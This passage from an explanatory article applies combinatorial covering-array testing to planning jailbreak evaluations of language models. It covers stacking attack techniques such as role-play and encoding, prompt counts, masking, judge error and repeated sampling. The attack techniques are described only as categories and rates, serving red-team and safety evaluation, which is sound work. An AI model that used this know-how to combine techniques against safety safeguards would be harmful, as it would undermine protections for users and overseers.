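| 10 factors, 2 values each | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| 10 factors, 4 values each | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| 25 factors, 4 values each | 39 | 233 | 1,320 |
| 10 factors, 10 values each | 172 | 2,367 | 29,231 |

Increasing the number of four-value factors from 10 to 25 adds only nine tests when covering pairs, but covering sets of four instead of pairs takes more than 20 times as many tests. A generator's list can also be much longer than the shortest possible one. For the ten on/off factors in the first row, the formula gives six tests, while ACTS generated ten.

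Rough estimates of the number of tests can be too low at higher strengths. In the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests might cover every set of four values for their device with 20 inputs. ACTS later generated 48,374 tests for a system of that size. That is still a tiny fraction of the 10^20 possible combinations, but it's too many if a person has to check each result.

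### What the guarantee leaves out

A covering array of strength t guarantees that every permitted combination of t values runs at least once. This is nearly as good as testing everything if no failure depends on more than t factors, but nobody can know in advance whether that condition holds. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, recommends covering every combination of four to six factors and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

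The guarantee applies only to the factors and values that the tester listed. Suppose a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but a programming error makes it refuse exactly $300. Tests with $100 and $305 would both give the right result, however many other settings the tester combined them with. Testers therefore try to include values at each limit and on either side of it.

An ordinary covering array also does not account for the order of events. The 2004 paper warns that combinatorial testing may work less well for software whose failures depend on that order. If a program fails only when a user logs out before saving, a test that saves and then logs out will pass even though it includes both actions.

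Running a combination doesn't help if nobody notices that the result is wrong. Crashes are easy to detect, but detecting a plausible wrong answer requires knowing the right one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. One solution is to write checks into the program, and the 2010 guide mentions a smart card project in which such checks found 80% to 90% of the errors.

A single run can also miss a failure that happens only some of the time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) raise this problem for machine-learning models in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, and it applies to language models whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. Running every test ten times would catch more of these failures but take ten times as much computation.

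When a test fails, the array doesn't show which combination caused the failure. In the four-switch example, suppose only test 4 fails, which has A, B and D on and C off. That test contains six pairs of values. Three of them also appear in tests that passed, so they can't cause the failure by themselves. The other three, which combine C off with A, B or D on, could be the cause, and so could larger combinations. The team needs more tests to find out which one is responsible.

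### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A test set can cover most combinations without being a covering array. For a system with 20 factors and four values each, ACTS covers every three-way combination of values in 209 tests. According to the guide, 209 random tests cover 96.4% of them. The guide's random test sets usually had to be more than three times as large as a covering array to reach complete coverage.

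In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. They generated more than 270,000 test sets for eight programs, including the Linux kernel. Some were purely random, and others were generated with a method that keeps tests different from each other. They compared each set's coverage with the share of known faults it found.

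3-way coverage predicted fault detection better than coverage at lower or higher strengths. On average, it accounted for about 59% of the variation in the share of faults found (R² = 0.59). Qin and colleagues explain that 2-way coverage soon approaches 100% and stops distinguishing between test sets, while at higher strengths there are so many combinations that every test set covers only a small share.

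The R² varied widely around the average from program to program. In one version of the experiment with the text-search tool GREP, it was about 0.95. In one with the compression tool GZIP, it was 0.04 for random test sets and 0.007 for the more varied ones, so coverage barely predicted how many faults a set would find.

For BusyBox, Drupal and Linux, the researchers recorded each fault as one or more combinations of values, and counted it as found when a test included one of those combinations. Covering more combinations therefore tends to find more faults by definition. The other five programs provide a better test of the link between coverage and faults, because their faults were small changes to the code and the researchers had to run the programs to find them.

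The size of the test sets may also explain part of the correlation. The sets ranged from 2 to 50 tests, and a larger set usually covers more combinations and finds more faults. A team choosing between two sets of 50 tests would need to know the correlation among sets of that size, which could be much weaker.

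## Applying combinatorial testing to attacks on language models

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have used a covering array to combine jailbreak techniques. In the closest precedent, *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice exam questions on eight subjects and changed the order of the four options. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six well-chosen ones include every relative order of any three options. In several cases, the model changed its answer in at least half of the six reordered versions.

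Reordering options is much easier than combining attacks. Software can move an option without damaging it, and the tester knows the right answer.

### Turning attacks into a test plan

The obvious factors are the techniques. With the MLCommons taxonomy, each of the seventeen leaves can be a factor that is either on or off. A team could instead treat the eight categories as factors and the leaves as their values, but a factor takes only one value per prompt. Changes to characters and changes to whole phrases belong to the same category, so no prompt in the plan could combine them, even if the plan reached 100% pairwise coverage.

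"On" also stands for an unlimited number of wordings. Zymet and colleagues worked with more than 13,000 short descriptions of tactics and about 50,000 harmful requests. Choosing one request and two tactics gives over 8 trillion possible instructions. Nobody can test all pairs at that level of detail, so a test plan has to cover types of technique and use a few wordings of each.

The list of forbidden pairs should contain only pairs of techniques that contradict each other, such as demands for a one-word answer and a long story. If the team's software fails to combine two techniques, an attacker might still combine them by hand. Listing that pair as forbidden would remove it from the total and raise the coverage figure without any extra tests.

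The choice of seed prompts also affects the result. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 in each harm category. Two reviewers then chose 24 per category, favoring short, direct prompts that software could easily transform. Techniques probably stay intact more often in such prompts than in long, rambling ones, and the 264 seeds aren't a random sample of harmful requests.

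Finally, the team has to decide how many answers to collect for each prompt and who or what will judge them. Unlike most programs, a language model can pass a test on one run and fail the same test on the next, so the team can only estimate its failure rate.

### Covering every pair of seventeen techniques

Eight tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of seventeen techniques. Dwyer and Stevens (2022) describe the construction in *Covering arrays*. Each technique gets a different column of on/off settings, which is off in the first test and on in four of the other seven. Any two techniques are therefore both off in the first test. Both are on together at least once, because four plus four is more than seven. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because their columns differ but contain the same number of "on" entries. Eight tests allow 35 such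 columns. Seven tests would not be enough, because the formula for the largest array gives a maximum of 15 techniques.

These tests combine more techniques than any sensible attacker would. The first is the plain request, so the other seven have to hold 17 × 4 = 68 uses of a technique, or nearly ten per prompt. If the team only wanted techniques to appear together, a single prompt with all seventeen would cover all 136 pairs. Pairwise coverage therefore means little without a limit on how many techniques a prompt can combine.

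Suppose the limit is three techniques per prompt. Each technique has to meet 16 others, at most two at a time, so it has to appear in at least eight prompts. That makes 136 appearances. With three per prompt, the plan needs at least 45.3 prompts, so 46. Fort and Hedlund (1958), in *Minimal Coverings of Pairs by Triples*, studied this problem, and *Projective Covering Designs* credits them with proving that the bound

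⌈17/3 × ⌈16/2⌉⌉ = 46

is always achievable for sets of three. The plan wastes almost nothing, because 46 sets contain 138 pairs and only two of those are repeats.

With exactly two techniques per prompt, every pair needs its own prompt, for a total of 136, or 272 if order matters. Sets of three also reduce the ordered total, to 92 prompts, because applying each of the 46 sets in one order and then in reverse covers every pair in both orders.

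| Limit on stacking | Prompts per seed | Prompts for 264 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2,112 |
| Three techniques | 46 | 12,144 |
| Three techniques, both orders | 92 | 24,288 |
| Two techniques | 136 | 35,904 |
| Two techniques, both orders | 272 | 71,808 |

These numbers assume one model and one answer per prompt. Measuring interactions also requires testing the plain request and each technique alone, which adds 18 prompts per seed, or 4,752 in total. Only the plans with two techniques per prompt give a success rate for each pair by itself. If a set of three succeeds, the team still has to test the three pairs within it to find out which techniques mattered.

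Testing different wordings of each technique quickly increases the number of prompts needed. If the team writes three versions of each technique and tests every version with every version of the others, there are 136 × 9 = 1,224 pairs to cover. At three pairs per prompt, that takes at least 408 prompts per seed, or 107,712 for all 264 seeds.

A team with less money could use each of the 46 sets once in each of the eleven harm categories, instead of applying every set to every seed. This takes only 506 prompts and still tests every pair of techniques in every category. The plan is less sensitive, because each set gets only eleven attempts. It has a 91% chance of catching a set that succeeds 20% of the time, but only a 43% chance of catching one that succeeds 5% of the time.

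### When techniques hide each other

A prompt can contain a pair of techniques without testing that pair, because a third technique interferes. Software testers call this masking.

One technique may erase another, as happened to many of the automatically joined pairs described earlier. If each technique independently had an 80% chance of surviving, all of them would survive in 64% of prompts that combine two techniques, 51% of those that combine three, and 11% of those that combine ten. Actual survival rates can be lower. If pairs survived only as often as the median pair that Bugnot and colleagues tested on DeepSeek, about 66 of 264 prompts would contain both techniques. The team should therefore calculate coverage from the finished prompts, not from the plan.

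A technique can also trigger a refusal that hides the effects of the other techniques in the prompt. One such technique would spoil four of the seven stacked prompts in the eight-test plan, and at least eight sets in the 46-set plan. Each of those sets contains a pair of other techniques that usually appears in no other set, so the team would count about eight pairs as tested when they weren't.

One remedy is to require each pair to appear at least twice, with a different third technique each time. Gordon and Stinson's *Coverings* defines designs that repeat pairs, but its definition allows the same set to be used again, which doesn't help if the third technique is the problem. Repeating every pair roughly doubles the plan, adding about 12,000 prompts. I think it makes more sense to find the technique that sets off refusals and then test the eight hidden pairs alone, which takes 2,112 prompts.

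To find it, the team has to tell a refusal from a failure to read the prompt, which the MLCommons team couldn't do from its results. Using the same techniques to send a harmless question with a known answer could help separate the two. A correct answer would show that the model can read the prompt, while a refusal would suggest that it reacts to the techniques themselves.

### How often to repeat each prompt

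A language model may refuse a prompt nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts needed to see at least one failure with 95% probability is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Failure rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Repeating each of the 12,144 prompts 59 times would take 716,496 answers per model and would still miss some failures. If 1,000 of the prompts each had a 5% failure rate, the team would see no failure on nearly 50 of them.

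Testers have to repeat a prompt to find out whether that particular prompt ever gets an unsafe answer. If they only want to know whether a set of techniques gets unsafe answers 5% of the time on average across requests, they can use different seed prompts instead, and one answer for each of 264 seeds is more than enough. If all 264 answers are safe, the average rate of unsafe answers is probably below 1.1%, with 95% confidence. For a single harm category with 24 seeds, all answered safely, the limit is 12%. Both figures treat the seeds as a random sample of the requests that matter, but the seeds weren't sampled that way.

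The judge can both miss failures and raise false alarms. At the MLCommons judge's miss rate of 16.4%, a 5% failure rate would look like 4.2%, and the team would need 71 attempts instead of 59. False alarms are a bigger problem. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 attempts on a prompt that never fails, and it would flag about 7,000 safe answers over the whole plan. With the MLCommons judge's false-alarm rate of 37.9%, nearly every prompt would appear to fail at least once. People would have to confirm the failures before counting them.

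Measuring a failure rate is also much harder than observing a failure. In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) criticize security tests for often ignoring uncertainty, and propose using Bayesian models to estimate vulnerability to prompt injection. In a simple version of that approach, testers start by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 59 safe answers and no failures, a report might print "0%", even though there would still be a 4.6% chance that the true rate is above 5%.

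### What a passing test suite can miss

Good evidence on how reduced test plans perform comes from tests of models that answer questions about images. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every combination in a fixed library, so they could check exactly what a smaller set of tests would have missed. Their tests measure accuracy and don't involve safeguards.

They altered each image in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four possible strengths. Each of the 1,500 questions therefore had 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 400 versions with both changes, 40 with a single change, and the original. Four models produced 2.6 million answers in total.

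Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and in all 40 single-change versions, but it failed at least one combination of changes on 28.7% of them. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8% of 658 questions. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined-change tests, so averaging across tests would have made both look almost perfect.

Testing the harshest combinations still missed some failures. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 14.1% failed another combination on Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% did on Qwen3-VL. With a larger set of 100 combinations, which altered the image and the question at equal strength, those rates were 8.1% and 7.1%.

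Wan and Wang then compared ways to spend 25 tests per question. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each one found:

| Model | Random choice | Pairwise covering array | Strongest changes first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

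The covering array treated the type and strength of each change as four separate factors. It covered every pair of values but still missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions, because it tested each type of image change with each type of text change only once, at one of 16 possible combinations of strength, and many failures occurred at the other 15.

A jailbreak plan with one wording per technique has the same weakness. It would include only one test of role-play with encoding, using one version of each, and a different version might be the one that works. I expect such a plan to miss many successful attacks, though blurred photographs are only a rough guide to what attackers do. Planning the coverage still helped, since the array beat random choice on all four models by 6 to 15 percentage points.

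The learned order did best because the models tended to fail on the same combinations. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often the other three models had failed on them with different images. Collecting those results from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 calls to the other models, in addition to the 25 tests per question. A developer that tests every new release in full already has such records and could use them to decide which combinations to try first on the next model.

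In the same study, Wan and Wang planned 661,500 inputs for each model, but only 384,069 were distinct, partly because some edits left a short question unchanged. They found this by comparing the finished inputs, and a jailbreak team would need the same check to know how many different tests it had run.

The failures were fairly stable. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred. Of the passing tests they reran for comparison, only 3 of 1,111 and 7 of 1,098 failed. But passing tests far outnumbered failures, so if they changed at those rates throughout the library, a second run would add roughly 600 new failures on one model and 1,700 on the other, compared with about 1,100 original failures on each. The rate may be lower elsewhere in the library, because the comparison tests were matched to the failures. Jailbreaks are probably less stable, since chatbots usually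 add some randomness when choosing each word, while the models in this study always chose the most likely one.

### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

A team that can't run every set of three techniques might predict the results from single techniques and pairs. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tried this on four image tasks and one text task, again with accidental damage instead of attacks.

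In their main experiment, each task had three types of damage, each either absent or at one of five strengths, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings. One has no damage, 15 have one type, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The software ran the 91 settings with at most two types. It then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy on the other 125. If the order of the damage types had mattered, there would have been 916 settings.

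The predicted accuracy, averaged over many settings, was off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model calls than running every setting. The error was larger where it matters most, among settings with all three types at high strength, reaching 10.9 percentage points on one task. More than 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 points, but that figure includes the settings used for training. If all the larger errors were among the 125 new settings, up to one in six of the predictions for those settings missed by more than 10 points.

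Arif and colleagues also give a statistical test for whether the types of damage act independently. If they do, a model that stays correct 90% of the time under one type and 80% under another should stay correct 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time under both. For jailbreaks, "correct" would mean "safe", so the model would be unsafe 28% of the time. This is the same baseline as in the earlier example, where two separate attempts have success rates of 10% and 20%. When pairs match the prediction, the team has some reason to skip larger combinations of the same techniques. Otherwise, it needs a statistical model that includes interactions.

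The three-part role-play prompts described earlier provide a rough test of the idea. Adding up the separate effects of the persona, scenario and suffix predicts a success rate of 36% for the complete prompt. Including the pairs as well, and adding effects in log-odds, predicts 95%. The actual rate was 80%. The estimate that included pairs was too high, but it would have shown a team that the complete prompt was dangerous, while the estimate from single parts would not have.

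For seventeen techniques, the team would run the plain request, the 17 single techniques and the 136 pairs, then predict the results for the 680 sets of three. This is harder than the problem in *TestifAI* because blur comes in degrees, so a result at strength three gives some evidence about strength four, while a technique that is only on or off has no nearby strengths to compare. The method also assumes that sets of three behave as the pairs suggest. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that it can go wrong when this assumption fails, and recommend running a modest number of larger combinations. Running a random 40 of the 680 sets would show how far to trust the other 640 predictions.

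### Planned coverage and adaptive search

A covering array spreads its tests evenly, whatever the results. An adaptive search makes more attempts where earlier ones succeeded, and it usually finds more failures for the same money. Zymet and colleagues, for example, tested a learner that did better than random choice in this way. No published experiment has compared an adaptive search with a covering array on jailbreaks.

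The two methods support different claims. When a search finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, and a person confirms it, the model has a weakness, regardless of how the search chose the prompt. But a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because it may have tried the wrong prompts. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes 28 runs of an automated search against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, produced an eightfold spread in outcomes and mattered more than the algorithm's settings, so a team that ran such a search once and found little could have been unlucky.

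A completed plan lets an auditor sign a more definite statement that the team tried all 136 pairs on these 264 requests, in these wordings, and that both techniques survived in a stated share of the prompts. If every answer was safe, the auditor can add a limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is 1.1% for any one of the 46 sets, or about 2.6% for all of them at once. Like the earlier limits, these assume that the seeds are representative and that the judge made no mistakes.

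Even a clean result is little evidence of safety against a patient attacker. If the true success rate were 1.1% on every request, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The plan also provides no evidence about wordings the team didn't write, sets of three it didn't run, or techniques missing from the taxonomy.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) combined the two methods to test self-driving cars, using covering arrays for settings with a fixed list of values and a search for continuous ones. For jailbreaks, a covering array could determine which techniques go together, and a search could look for the wording. Giving each of the 46 sets 100 search attempts on each of 24 seed prompts would take 110,400 answers, fewer than a sixth of the number needed to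 repeat the whole plan 59 times.

The team would have to report the two sets of results separately. The search looks for the worst wording, so its success rate can't be used as the average, and combining its results with those from the fixed plan would make the model look weaker than it did under the plan alone. The array would still improve the search, because without it the search may never try some pairs.
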